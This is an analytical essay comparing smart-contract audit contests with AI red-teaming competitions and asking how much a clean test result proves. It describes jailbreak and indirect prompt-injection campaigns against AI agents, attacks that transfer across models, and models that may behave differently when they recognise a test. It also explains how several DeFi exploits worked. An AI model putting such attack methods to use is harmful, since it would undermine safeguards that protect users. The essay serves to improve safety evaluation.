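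A model that answers none of the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, a widely used collection, could still have a true rate of harmful answers of 1 in 1,000, and the test barely distinguishes that rate from 1 in 2,000. A model with the higher rate would get through all 520 requests without a harmful answer 59% of the time, and one with the lower rate would do so 77% of the time. Dividing the first probability by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77. An evaluator who initially thought the two rates equally likely should therefore still give the higher one a 44% chance after a clean result.

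In general, if p1 is the worrying rate, p0 the acceptable rate and n the number of independent requests, a clean result multiplies the odds of the worrying rate by

[(1 − p1) / (1 − p0)]^n

A ratio of 1 would mean that the result was no evidence at all, and a ratio near 0 would be strong evidence of safety. Kaur gives the number of clean answers needed when the acceptable rate is half the worrying one:

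| Worrying rate | Answers needed to halve the odds | Answers needed to cut the odds to a tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 138 | 458 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,386 | 4,602 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 13,862 | 46,049 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 138,629 | 460,514 |

For fairly common harms, then, a clean result from an ordinary test is good evidence. At a worrying rate of 1 in 100, the 520 clean answers together cut the odds to about a fourteenth. Kaur takes 100,000 requests as the practical limit for a test, so at a rate of 1 in 100,000 a test can't meet even the weaker standard. For harms that rare, Kaur thinks developers should admit that clean results can't establish safety and rely on other kinds of evidence.

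A clean result always puts an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. After 520 harmless answers, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate on requests of that kind is below 0.57%, or about 1 in 174. This is much less reassuring than "no harmful answers", though both describe the same test.

At low failure rates, a single failure is more informative than a clean result. One harmful answer in 520 multiplies the odds that the failure rate is 1 in 1,000 rather than 1 in 2,000 by 1.54, while a clean result multiplies them by 0.77, a smaller change. If somebody can reproduce the failure, it also proves that the model is capable of the behaviour, which no number of harmless answers can rule out. But when the choice is between 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, one harmful answer in 520 favours the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would have given about five.

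All these figures assume that the requests are independent, but real test sets often contain many variations on a few templates. If each template has 25 versions and the answers to them have a correlation of 0.1, 520 requests give about as much information as 153 independent ones.

The problem is greater when the attacker is a person. Kaur argues that an expert who tries a hundred requests, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial, not a hundred. By this reasoning, the indirect prompt injection competition contained far fewer independent trials than attempts, since participants could learn from each response.

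### Why a better test beats a longer one

A longer test adds evidence slowly if a dangerous model is nearly as likely as a safe one to answer each request harmlessly. Kaur therefore recommends tests that usually succeed against dangerous models and usually fail against safe ones.

Suppose an attack campaign would succeed against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is dangerous fall to a ninth of what they were, because the campaign fails against 10% of dangerous models and 90% of safe ones. If each request on a fixed list succeeds 1 time in 1,000 against a dangerous model and 1 time in 2,000 against a safe one, about 4,400 requests would all have to fail to lower the odds as much.

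Now suppose a second campaign succeeds against 90% of dangerous models but also against 85% of safe ones. Five independent failures of this campaign are weaker evidence than one failure of the first, even though both have the same success rate against dangerous models. If the campaign succeeded equally often against both kinds of model, its failure would be no evidence. These percentages are hypothetical, but they show why a high attack success rate doesn't by itself make a test informative. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) addresses the related question of when attack success rates count as measurements of safety.

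The same arithmetic applies to an audit contest that finds nothing serious. If the judges make no mistakes, code with no serious flaws always gets a clean result, so a clean result multiplies the odds that the code contains a particular serious flaw by the chance that the crowd would have missed it. For a flaw as hard to find as the one that 13 of the 896 reviewers in LucidScan's contest found, a clean contest with 48 randomly chosen reviewers would roughly halve the odds. With 205 reviewers, it would cut them to about a twentieth of what they were before the contest.

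If there is a 50% chance that nobody in the crowd knows enough to recognise a flaw, a contest with no findings can at best halve the odds that the flaw exists, however many people take part. Adding one person with the right knowledge would help the sponsor more than doubling the crowd or extending the contest by a month.

It is hard to know how likely a crowd or a campaign was to find the problem. For AI models, Kaur recommends first trying the attack on a model known to have the dangerous ability. Developers routinely build such models, Kaur writes, but almost never report how often the attack succeeded. Even a high success rate on such a model could be misleading if the model under test behaves differently when it recognises a test.

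In 1972, Harlan Mills proposed estimating how many flaws software reviewers miss by planting known flaws and counting how many they find. Critics replied that planted flaws are much easier to find than natural ones, so a crowd that finds 90% of them may find a much smaller share of the real ones. Real flaws that surfaced only after a contest ended don't have this problem.

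## Critical flaws that contests missed

KyberSwap, Raft and Cork Protocol, which all ran financial services on smart contracts, each put their code through an audit contest and also paid for private reviews. All three later lost money to attackers, KyberSwap and Raft in November 2023 and Cork in May 2025. Each loss is stronger evidence against crowdsourced review if the contest's reviewers were given the faulty code.

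### 207 participants and no High finding

KyberSwap ran an exchange called Elastic, where people deposited assets for others to trade against. According to KyberSwap, somebody reported a vulnerability in the first version about 17 months after its December 2021 launch. The company strengthened the contracts, had the audit firm ChainSecurity review them, and deployed the new version in May 2023. ChainSecurity found one High and six Low severity flaws, and KyberSwap fixed all of them except one Low. ChainSecurity wrote in *KyberNetwork KyberSwapElasticV2 Audit* that the code had "a good level of security" and that a time-limited audit can't uncover every vulnerability.

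Sherlock then ran a contest on the deployed contracts. The 207 participants submitted 116 reports, and the judges rejected 113. The other three described two distinct Medium findings, for which KyberSwap paid about $78,200. One concerned an outside software library, and the other concerned the contract that routes trades. On 22 November 2023, an attacker started draining Elastic's pools, and losses exceeded $48 million.

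BlockSec's *#3* (2024) traces the loss to the contract rounding a number in the wrong direction. Elastic divided possible prices into ranges, and the money available for trading changed whenever the price moved between ranges. The rounding error made the contract track the price's position incorrectly, so it counted some of the money twice.

The faulty calculation was KyberSwap's own variation on Uniswap's design. Zealynx's *Shadow Arena #021*, a training exercise based on the case, explains that Elastic changed the design so that trading fees went straight back into the pool. The contract therefore had to track two amounts where Uniswap tracked one. Zealynx says the contest covered "this exact code". The code probably hadn't changed by November, because KyberSwap had postponed fixing the two Medium flaws until its next deployment.

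All 207 reviewers missed this flaw. If it had been as easy to find as the one that 13 of 896 people reported in LucidScan's contest, a random group of 207 would have had only about a 5% chance of missing it. So either it was harder to find, or many of the 207 never studied the calculation. ChainSecurity's auditors also missed it, as did anyone who looked for it under the bug bounty that KyberSwap opened in August 2023.

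### The question about rounding in Raft

Raft issued R, a digital token meant to stay worth one dollar. Users borrowed R against collateral they deposited. Trail of Bits reviewed the code for two weeks in April 2023, and its report, *Raft* (2023), lists eight findings, none above Medium severity. A contest on the Hats Finance platform followed in May and paid out $64,000 of an $80,000 prize pool for 3 High, 4 Medium and 11 Low findings, plus one way to reduce running costs. Like many bug bounties, Hats pays only for the first report of a flaw.

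On 10 November, an attacker created 6.7 million R without proper backing and sold it. Blockworks' *Raft Finance floats user bailout plan after odd exploit* puts the loss at about $3.3 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. The attacker then destroyed 1,570 of the 1,575 ether. *Raft*, an article on the cryptocurrency-hack news site Rekt, attributes this to a mistake in the attacker's code.

The flaw was again in the rounding. Raft recorded deposits as shares, which a smart contract can store only in whole units. Suppose one unit is worth 100 tokens and somebody deposits a single token. The contract must credit them with either nothing or a whole unit. If it rounds down, the depositor loses one token, but if it rounds up, they gain 99. Raft rounded up, which hardly matters while a unit is worth almost nothing, but the attacker first found a way to make each unit very valuable.

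According to Zealynx's *Shadow Arena #014*, neither Trail of Bits nor the contest caught this, although the contest's eight files included the 92-line file that handled shares. Viggiano (2023) came close in June, a month after the contest, during a two-day review of Raft's code. Viggiano asked whether that file was right to round up for both debt and collateral, advised rounding collateral down when creating new shares, rated the issue's severity "Undefined", and suggested researching its effects further.

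The attacker also used code that wasn't in the contest. In September, Vispute (2023) spent three days reviewing new contracts that let Raft charge interest on loans. ImmuneBytes' *Raft Protocol Exploit* places the faulty rounding in the older collateral token but describes the attack as coming through one of these newer contracts. The contest reviewers had therefore seen the mistake but not the exact route the attacker used to take the money. It is unclear whether they could have demonstrated a theft using only the May version.

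Raft acknowledged that the reviews by Trail of Bits and Hats had not detected the vulnerabilities. In Blockworks' *Latest DeFi exploits show audits are no guarantee*, Michael Lewellen of OpenZeppelin said that a mismatch between the reviewed code and the live code was not the problem. He also noted that Trail of Bits had recommended better testing and verification. Vispute had asked for tests of complex situations, including liquidations (forced closures of loans), and Raft was still adding them. The attacker used a liquidation to raise the value of the shares.

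### Cork's two flaws

Cork sold protection against one digital asset losing its intended value relative to another. BlockSec's *#6 Cork Protocol Incident* (2026) describes how an attacker combined two independent flaws to take about $12 million.

One flaw was in a pricing rule. Cork's markets expired after a fixed term, and the contracts set the opening price of the next market from the average annual cost of protection in the old one. Cork Protocol's *May 28 2025 Exploit Post-Mortem* (2025) gives the example of a price of 0.02, which implies a cost of 2% a year when a year remains but 17,520% when only an hour remains. The attacker made a small purchase minutes before a market expired. Hardly anyone else had traded in that market, so this purchase dominated the average, and one of the two tokens in the new market started out almost free.

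The other flaw was in the Cork Hook, a contract that connected Cork to Uniswap. The contract didn't verify who was calling it, so the attacker could pass it false information and obtain the second token. Anyone holding both tokens could exchange them for the deposited assets.

Cork listed five reviews in its post-mortem and wrote that none of its audits had flagged the missing check. Some of the reviewers replied that it was never their job to look there:

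| Date | Reviewer | What Cork says it covered | Position on the hook |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Sherlock, by contest | The whole initial codebase | Sherlock says it did not audit it |
| October 2024 | Quantstamp | Core contracts | Outside the scope, according to Rekt |
| October to December 2024 | Runtime Verification | The whole initial codebase | Outside the scope for lack of time |
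| December 2024 to January 2025 | Cantina | The hook and two other components | Cantina's chief executive cites confidentiality |
| May 2025 | Cantina | The whole protocol | Audit not finished before the attack |

Rekt's *Cork Protocol* includes statements from Sherlock and Runtime Verification. Runtime Verification said that creating a market required permission when it reviewed the code. By the time of the attack, anyone could create a market, and the attacker created one as part of the theft. Runtime Verification's *Cork Protocol* (2024) lists no Critical or High findings, but that is little evidence of how secure the system was after this change.

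### Sherlock and Cantina on who was to blame

Jack Sanford, Sherlock's chief executive, published an analysis within days of the post-mortem. According to Rekt's *After the Post-Mortem*, Sanford pointed out that Sherlock, Quantstamp and Runtime Verification had documented exactly which code they reviewed. Cantina and Spearbit, which merged in late May 2025, had used private code repositories and omitted the identifiers showing which version they examined.

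Sanford also compared the results of Sherlock's 12-day contest, in which 39 reviewers found ten critical flaws, with those of Cantina's 22-day private contest, which found none of the ten. But Sanford was criticising a direct competitor, and the comparison is weak because Cork may have fixed those flaws before Cantina's contest began.

The chief executive of Cantina and Spearbit, whom Rekt calls Hari, told the site that Sanford's article was "a gross misrepresentation of facts". When asked for specific errors, Hari said confidentiality agreements prevented any disclosure but promised to reveal more later. Sanford's complaint about the missing documentation is therefore more convincing than the suggestion that Cantina's reviewers were less capable. But if Cork's list is accurate, Cantina missed the flaw even though it was the only reviewer whose finished work covered the hook.

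The attacker then posted a message on the blockchain that began "sherlock missed it". The attacker considered the pricing flaw more important than the hook, because there were many ways to get the second token. The attacker may not be truthful, but the point about pricing deserves an answer, and Sherlock's defence concerns only the hook. Cork says that Sherlock's contest covered the whole initial codebase, but Cork doesn't say in its post-mortem whether the pricing rule was in that version or changed afterwards. If the rule was there and stayed the same, 39 reviewers missed one of the two flaws used in the attack.

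### Which misses count against the crowd

A contest can't find a flaw in code that it doesn't cover. Sherlock says its contest had no chance to catch the missing check in Cork's hook. Disputes about coverage are common because many audit reports don't define their scope clearly. *Do We Agree on What an “Audit” Is?* (Qasse, Hamdaqa and Hjálmtýsson, 2026) examined 160 reports from 26 audit firms and found that they often omitted the exact code version and a list of the parts under review. Sponsors can avoid such disputes by publishing both before a contest begins.

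Reviewers also can't find flaws that developers add later. Qasse and colleagues cite Team Finance, which lost about $14.5 million in 2022 through a function its developers wrote after the initial audit. Similarly, Cork let anyone create a market, which removed a restriction that Runtime Verification had assumed.

Other flaws arise between systems. Cork built its hook on code from Uniswap. On 6 February 2025, Uniswap added a feature that performs the missing check for developers, but Cork had launched a week earlier with an older version. A contest could catch such a flaw, but a reviewer needs to understand both systems, and the rules may not reward a partial discovery. In its *Post-Incident* (2025), Cork Protocol complained that audit firms had sometimes dismissed vulnerability reports because they lacked a working attack, and pointed out that attackers increasingly chain several minor flaws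 together. A reviewer who found only one of Cork's two flaws might have struggled to show a judge that it was serious.

KyberSwap's contest is the clearest case against the crowd, because contestants had the right version of the code and the flaw was visible in it. Raft's contest is a weaker case because the attacker used a newer contract. Cork's contest may count against the crowd for missing the pricing flaw, but not for missing the flaw in the hook if Sherlock is right about the scope.

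Viggiano's question about Raft also shows that noticing a flaw isn't always enough. BetterBank lost roughly $5 million in 2025 to a flaw that its auditors had rated low severity, and Qasse and colleagues report that BetterBank's developers never fully implemented the auditors' fix. BetterBank already knew about the flaw, so more reviewers would not have helped. Raft needed somebody to spend a few more days working out what the rounding could do.

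Private auditors also overlook rounding errors. They had reviewed KyberSwap, Raft and Balancer, an exchange that lost more than $100 million in November 2025. Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) attributes that loss to a rounding-direction error too. It warns that the usual rule of rounding in favour of the system and against the user no longer catches every edge case, and recommends thoroughly testing the properties that must always hold.

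### What audits report and what causes losses

Individual cases don't show which kinds of flaw cause most of the damage. *The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) compares 23,818 published findings from 22 security firms with 218 attacks that cost about $7.76 billion, using data from January 2022 to March 2026. The attacks come from Rekt's archive, and Beyer works for an audit firm, Oak Security.

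| Type of problem | Share of audit findings | Share of money lost |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen private keys | Negligible | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Negligible | 19.5% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 4.3% | 8.6% |
| Errors in the program's logic | 14.6% | 3.8% |
| Arithmetic overflow and similar errors | 5.4% | 3.7% |

In price manipulation, an attacker distorts a price that a contract relies on, for example to borrow far more than their collateral is worth. Its share of losses is twice its share of findings. Beyer attributes 49.6% of losses to stolen keys, deception and other causes outside the code. If those are excluded, the gap widens, with price manipulation making up about 17% of the remaining losses. It also caused 43 of the 218 attacks, or one in five.

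This doesn't mean that auditors are bad at finding price manipulation. Developers normally fix the flaws in an audit report before launch, so a type of flaw that auditors always catch would produce many findings and no losses. The findings also include thousands of minor points about code quality, which nobody could use to steal anything. A few huge thefts dominate the losses. The largest, from the exchange Bybit, accounts for 18.4% of the total, so the percentages would be different if it had failed. Beyer warns that findings and attacks come from different populations and that neither should be treated as a sample of the other.

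Some of Beyer's classifications are also questionable. The paper attributes the $624 million Ronin theft to stolen keys, which it counts as a human cause, yet its 2022 total for human causes is only $502 million. Ronin must therefore be in another category. Moving it to human causes would raise their share of losses from about half to 58%.

Of the 218 attacks, 105 hit projects with at least one public audit, and these accounted for about 55% of the losses. Beyer looked at the twelve largest and judged that nine had causes outside what a normal audit covers. In the other three, the faulty code was newer than the audit, outside its scope, or on a path the auditors had not fully explored. A path "not fully explored" could easily include a flaw in plain view, so Beyer's figures don't show how often auditors overlooked such flaws.

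### Why a list of hacks gives no miss rate

Dividing the number of hacked projects by the number of contests can understate how often contests miss serious flaws, because it counts only the flaws that a hack has made public. Suppose that platforms have run 500 contests and that attackers later exploited flaws which five of the crowds had overlooked, which suggests a miss rate of 1%. If another 35 crowds also overlooked a serious flaw that nobody has discovered or exploited, the true rate is 8%.

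Many flaws probably never lead to a hack. Beyer cites a study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Attackers exploited fewer than 2% of them, partly because most held little money. KyberSwap's first version contained a vulnerability for 17 months, but it would not appear in a list of hacks because somebody reported it before any user lost money. Statistical estimates based on overlap are meant to count such unseen flaws, but they also have problems.

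Comparing hack rates for code with and without a contest would not solve this. A project that can afford a large prize pool probably also holds more money, which makes it a better target, but it has often already paid for a private audit, which removes the easier flaws. A difference in hack rates might therefore have nothing to do with the contest.

The same problem affects any comparison between contests and private audits. Beyer doesn't separate the two, and Qasse and colleagues studied how firms write their reports rather than how many flaws they miss. Immunefi compared findings per contest and per audit but didn't control for differences in the code. A fair study would give the same version of the same code to a firm and a crowd, keep their results apart, and then follow the code for several years to see what both had missed. KyberSwap comes closer to such a study than Raft or Cork, because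 ChainSecurity and Sherlock's crowd reviewed nearly the same code within a few months, and both overlooked the flaw.

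## Whether crowds find AI failures the way they find software bugs

Audit contests don't record who read a faulty file and noticed nothing, but an AI red-team competition's website logs every attempt, including failed ones. AI competitions should therefore be better for studying how a crowd's results grow with its size. Comparing the two is still difficult, mainly because nobody has settled what counts as one AI failure.

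### Competitions from 2023 to 2026

HackAPrompt, an early public competition in 2023, collected more than 600,000 attempts to make three language models ignore their instructions. In a 2024 contest at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams built defences to stop a model revealing a secret and then attacked one another's defences, all of which failed at least once. The next year's conference featured a Microsoft challenge that ran from December 2024 to February 2025, according to MSRC's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)* (2025). Participants tried to make an AI email assistant take actions that its user had not authorised (*LLMail-Inject*, 2025).

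The Agent Red Teaming Challenge of spring 2025 was much larger. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports about 1.8 million attempts by almost 2,000 participants and more than 62,000 successes. Participants broke every model and together produced every forbidden behaviour. In the indirect prompt injection competition, whose results came out in March 2026, 464 participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times.

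Gray Swan now counts 19 public competitions and 8.5 million red-teaming conversations in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* that the company's largest competition so far opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes. Gray Swan doesn't appear to have published the results yet. Smaller academic contests also continue. The *Technical Report on the CVPR 2026@AdvML Workshop Challenge* (2026) describes one on AI models that drive cars, in which 21 teams qualified for the second phase and the organisers later removed two teams from the ranking.

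Headcounts are as hard to interpret here as in audit contests. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the Arena's community had grown to about 15,000 people, measured by membership of its chat channel. The 464 people who entered the indirect prompt injection competition would be about 3% of that. Fredrikson also said that fewer people were now able and willing to attack leading models, because attacking an agent takes more technical skill than fooling a chatbot.

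### Successes that kept pace with attempts

Success rates in the indirect prompt injection competition ranged from 0.5% of attempts against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each model, Dziemian and colleagues plotted the running total of successes against the number of attempts, and the lines were roughly straight. Honig's curves for audit contests flattened as more reviewers joined, because later reviewers mostly reported flaws that others had already reported.

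The straight lines could mean that language models have an almost endless supply of weaknesses, or simply that people kept reusing the same ones. In an audit contest, a second report of the same flaw doesn't increase the number of findings, but in the AI competition, somebody with a working attack could adapt it to another scenario or model and add another success each time. Suppose a crowd discovers ten weaknesses in its first thousand attempts and none afterwards, but 3% of its later attempts exploit one of those ten. The number of successes will keep rising in a straight line without any new discoveries.

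Some details of the competition fit this explanation. Several curves became steeper between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, and Dziemian and colleagues link sharp rises for two models to the discovery of attacks that worked widely. The organisers also released the scenarios in waves, so participants got new targets partway through.

Excluding four trial scenarios, participants broke Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37 scenarios. They broke Claude Opus 4.5 in only 13, after about 12,000 attempts. If those attempts had been spread evenly across the scenarios, each with a 0.5% chance of success, only about seven scenarios would have remained unbroken, but 24 did. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others or received much less attention, just as some flaws in a contract are much harder to find than the average.

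The top 50 participants, about one in nine, accounted for roughly 88% each of attempts, submissions and successes. That is an average of around 4,800 attempts and 150 successes per person, compared with about 80 attempts and two or three successes for everyone else.

Dziemian and colleagues attribute this to a few skilled people, but because the shares are equal, the explanation could also be effort. If the same 50 people led all the counts, they succeeded about as often per attempt as the rest and got most of the successes by trying sixty times as much. Skill may still have mattered, for instance if the best attackers spent their time on the hardest models.

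The competition can't show whether a larger crowd would have done better. Success rates had no clear link to the number of people who attacked a model, and Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that the rates differed because of the models themselves. But most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Nobody has published a test that gave one model 30 attackers and an equally robust model 300.

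### One attack that worked in 21 scenarios

Because the indirect prompt injection competition discarded only identical texts as duplicates, changing one word was enough to create a new success.

To see how similar the successful attacks were, Dziemian and colleagues took a sample of 2,679, with at most nine for any combination of model and scenario. They linked attacks with very similar wording and looked for families that had worked in at least three scenarios. They found five:

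| Attacks in the family | Scenarios broken | Models broken | People who contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

The abstract mentions "universal attack strategies" that worked across 21 of 41 scenarios, but that figure comes from one family of nearly identical attacks by one participant. An audit judge might have treated the family as a single finding, whereas the competition counted at least 63 successes from it, and probably more, since the sample was capped. The counting rules would allow one weakness to account for thousands of the 8,648 successes.

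In audit terms, four of the five families were solo findings. Published counts of how many people found the same attack on an AI system are rare, and this one is rough. Two people who had the same idea but worded it differently would be counted in different families, so the count may understate how many people had each idea. These families are also a poor guide to the rest, because there are only five and they were chosen for working widely.

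Looser grouping gives very different totals. Dziemian and colleagues used AI models to help sort all the attempts into 27 broad strategies, and a typical attempt used about four of them. The same competition produced 8,648 failures if every distinct text counts, 37 if each broken scenario counts once, and 13 if each broken model counts once. Dziemian and colleagues say it is unclear how to remove duplicates when one participant keeps using the same strategy.

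Different models probably share some underlying weaknesses. Dziemian and colleagues reran the sampled attacks on all 13 models in the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had originally beaten Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL 235B, one of the weaker models, never worked on Claude Opus 4.5. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* found the same pattern a year earlier. An organiser who tests only an easy model will therefore learn little about a robust one.

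### Why 12.7% and 3.4% can describe the same competition

The average success rate was 12.7% in the 2025 challenge and 3.2% in the later competition, but these rates aren't directly comparable. The first is successes per user session, and the second is successes per attempt. Dividing the 2025 challenge's 62,000 successes by its 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4%, so most of the apparent improvement in agent safety comes from the different denominators.

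In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues set out two conditions under which success rates can be compared. The first is that the rates estimate quantities which it makes sense to compare. They criticise a study that reported an 89% success rate for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study's own method got 392 answers to each harmful request and a trained model picked the most promising one, while the rival got a single answer. If a request has a 1% chance of producing a harmful answer each time, the chance of at least one in 392 is

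1 − (1 − 0.01)^392 = 98%

This is the same formula as for a crowd of reviewers, except that answers replace reviewers. A success rate therefore means little unless the number of tries is also given.

The second condition is that the measurements are accurate, and judges make this harder. If a is the true success rate, t the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that the judge wrongly accepts, the measured rate will on average be

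t × a + f × (1 − a)

Suppose attacks on two models both succeed 50% of the time, and the judge is right about 80% of the attempts on each. If the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks on the first model and counts 16% of failed ones as successes, the measured success rate is 46%. If those figures are 90% and 30% for the second model, its measured rate is 60%, which makes it look less safe than the first even though the two are equally safe.

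Counting failed attempts as successes distorts the measured success rate most when real successes are rare. If 0.5% of attempts truly succeed, a judge who recognises every success but also accepts 1% of failures would report a rate of about 1.5%. The indirect prompt injection competition had some protection against this, because in nearly every scenario a program checked whether the agent had taken the forbidden action.

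Comparisons within that competition are safer than comparisons with other events, because the models faced the same kinds of scenario and the same judges, and participants couldn't see the models' names. But participants chose where to spend their effort, and one model joined only for the second wave. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating the rates as measures of security in real use. The ranking seems more reliable than the rates. When they reran the sample of attacks, Claude Opus 4.5 was again the most robust model, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, by far the weakest in the competition, did slightly better than two others.

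Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that only tries to show a failure is possible. An organiser who wants examples to learn from doesn't need a valid success rate, just as an audit sponsor can fix a flaw without knowing what share of reviewers found it.

### An invited group and an open demo

Anthropic had two different crowds test the same kind of defence, classifiers, in quick succession. These are separate AI models that screen what users ask and what the main model answers, and block forbidden content. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that gets the model to answer all or nearly all of a list of questions it should refuse.

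The first test was by invitation, and Anthropic chose participants for their available time, experience and ethical judgement (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, *Constitutional Classifiers*, 2025). The second was a public demo in February 2025. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports the results.

| | Invited test | Open demo |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 405 invited from 800 applicants | Anyone |
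| Participants counted | 183 | 339 |
| Duration | About two months | Seven days |
| Estimated effort | 4,720 hours (90% interval 3,242 to 7,417) | 3,700 hours |
| Forbidden questions | 10, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 8, on chemical weapons |
| Feedback | Usually one retry after grading | Automatic grading during the demo |
| People who got through every question | 0 | 4 |
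| Universal jailbreaks | 0 | 1, plus a borderline case |

The open crowd succeeded in a week where a selected group had failed in two months, but this may not mean that open crowds are better, because the defence had almost certainly changed. The prototype in the invited test refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it useless as a product but should also have made it harder to get past. Anthropic then developed a version that raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points, and the demo apparently used this newer system. The open crowd also had fewer questions, a narrower subject and quicker feedback, and any of these could explain its success.

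The participant counts also follow different rules. Sharma and colleagues counted someone as active after at least 15 queries and three blocks. Anthropic reports 339 participants in the demo, but the same number appears in its chart for those who passed the first question, so the count may leave out anyone who tried that question and failed.

No one got through every question in the demo's first five days, but four participants did in the last two, so a test that ended on the Friday would have missed them. In the invited test, none of the 113 reports showed all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unprotected model gives. By a stricter standard, which required similar detail, the best participant got six questions answered across all their reports.

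The result also depends on what counts as success. The software developer Simon Willison was disappointed that Anthropic had asked for one universal jailbreak, and thought that answers to only some of the questions would still reveal worrying gaps. Nine of the invited reports had more than six questions answered at the half-detail standard. Sharma and colleagues reply, in effect, that many of the high-scoring answers were less useful than they looked, because participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the defence.

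Anthropic's later tests use a unit closer to an audit finding. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) counts high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that answer more than five of eight target questions. This avoids counting every successful message, though two similar attacks could still count as two. An older system had 13 vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries, and a redesigned one had 2 in 226,000, about half the rate. But the counts are very small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced about four vulnerabilities, and two or fewer would turn up by chance roughly one time in five.

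### How an AI failure differs from a flaw in code

A working demonstration of a code flaw normally gives the same result every time the judge runs it, but language models often give different answers to the same input. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks on the same models, many failed. Some participants must also have abandoned attacks that would have worked on another try.

A crowd finds such a weakness only if somebody thinks of the right attack and it works when they try it. Suppose 2% of participants would think of the attack and it works half the time. If they each try it once, any given participant has a 1% chance of finding the weakness, and the organiser needs 299 participants for a 95% chance that somebody does. If they each try it five times, 154 participants are enough. Repeating an attack can therefore help as much as nearly doubling the crowd, whereas rereading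 code has no real equivalent effect.

Participants in AI competitions also can't read the system they are attacking. An audit reviewer can read a contract line by line and know which functions are left to check. Participants in the prompt injection competition saw the conversation and the agent's response, but not why the agent had responded that way. Even a developer with full access to a model usually can't point to the part that caused a failure. So although Dziemian and colleagues found that attacks work on several models, they could only suggest that the models share a weakness in how they learn to follow instructions.

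People also disagree about what an AI failure is. Judges in audit contests argue about severity, but few people would defend a contract that lets strangers withdraw the deposits. Chouldechova and colleagues examined ten supposedly harmful requests about politics from a published study. Answering one of them would clearly have broken the AI company's policy, answering two others clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) notes that people judge the same content differently across languages and cultures, and that researchers have not agreed how to decide whether an attack succeeded. Organisers can reduce the problem by choosing behaviours that a program can check, such as a payment to the wrong account, but this leaves out harms that a person has to judge.

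AI models also change quickly. An audit contest's sponsor freezes its code and can launch the version that the crowd reviewed. AI competitions can freeze their targets too, as Anthropic did with the classifiers in its demo, but the results soon go out of date. The prompt injection competition tested GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in late 2025. By November 2026, Gray Swan was publishing test results for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon.

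*Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), calls security evaluation "a continuously moving target". It values competitions because people, unlike fixed tests, adapt to the current models. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) likewise reports that the common robustness tests have become too easy for the company's latest models. Developers still rely partly on old results. Anthropic, for example, has cited large-scale red teaming of earlier classifiers, together with tests of the release candidate, as evidence for a newer system. The earlier results are relevant if the systems are similar, but Cork's experience shows that one change after a review can invalidate its conclusions.

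Finally, fixing a reported AI failure may leave its cause in place. Adding a missing check to a contract stops every attack that depends on the omission, but a model trained to resist a particular attack may still fail against a variation. Cunningham and colleagues found new ways past Anthropic's earlier classifiers and redesigned the classifiers in response. Participants then found fewer vulnerabilities, but still some.

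Some AI failures have a fix that resembles one in code. Dziemian and colleagues recommend limiting what agents can do and keeping untrusted text away from the parts of the system that control their actions. A hidden instruction can't make an agent pay anyone if the agent has no permission to make payments. Judges could count all the attacks that such a limit would stop as one finding, if they were willing to judge the system around the model as well as the model.

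### Lessons from audit contests that still apply

In both fields, a crowd's failure to find a flaw is weak evidence that a determined specialist couldn't find one. Cunningham and colleagues tested a lower-compute version of their redesigned system through a bounty programme. Participants sent 569,000 queries, and no single attack got answers to all eight questions that were about as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts working outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, although they needed considerable effort and automated tools. Similarly, the 207 reviewers in KyberSwap's contest missed a flaw that one attacker later found.

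The advice to record exactly what the crowd examined also applies to AI, and matters more there because so much can change without an outsider noticing. One apparent universal jailbreak in Anthropic's invited test turned out to exploit a mistake in how engineers had installed the classifiers, which let some text through after the system had flagged it. The prompt injection results describe models without the extra filters that some companies normally add, because the organisers asked for those to be switched off. The risk may differ for someone who uses the same model with its filters on.

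Rules that depend on counting findings don't carry over from security audits to AI red teaming. Audit sponsors can watch for when new reviewers mostly report known flaws, but an AI organiser who counts successful attacks may never see that point. Estimates based on overlap between findings fail for the same reason.

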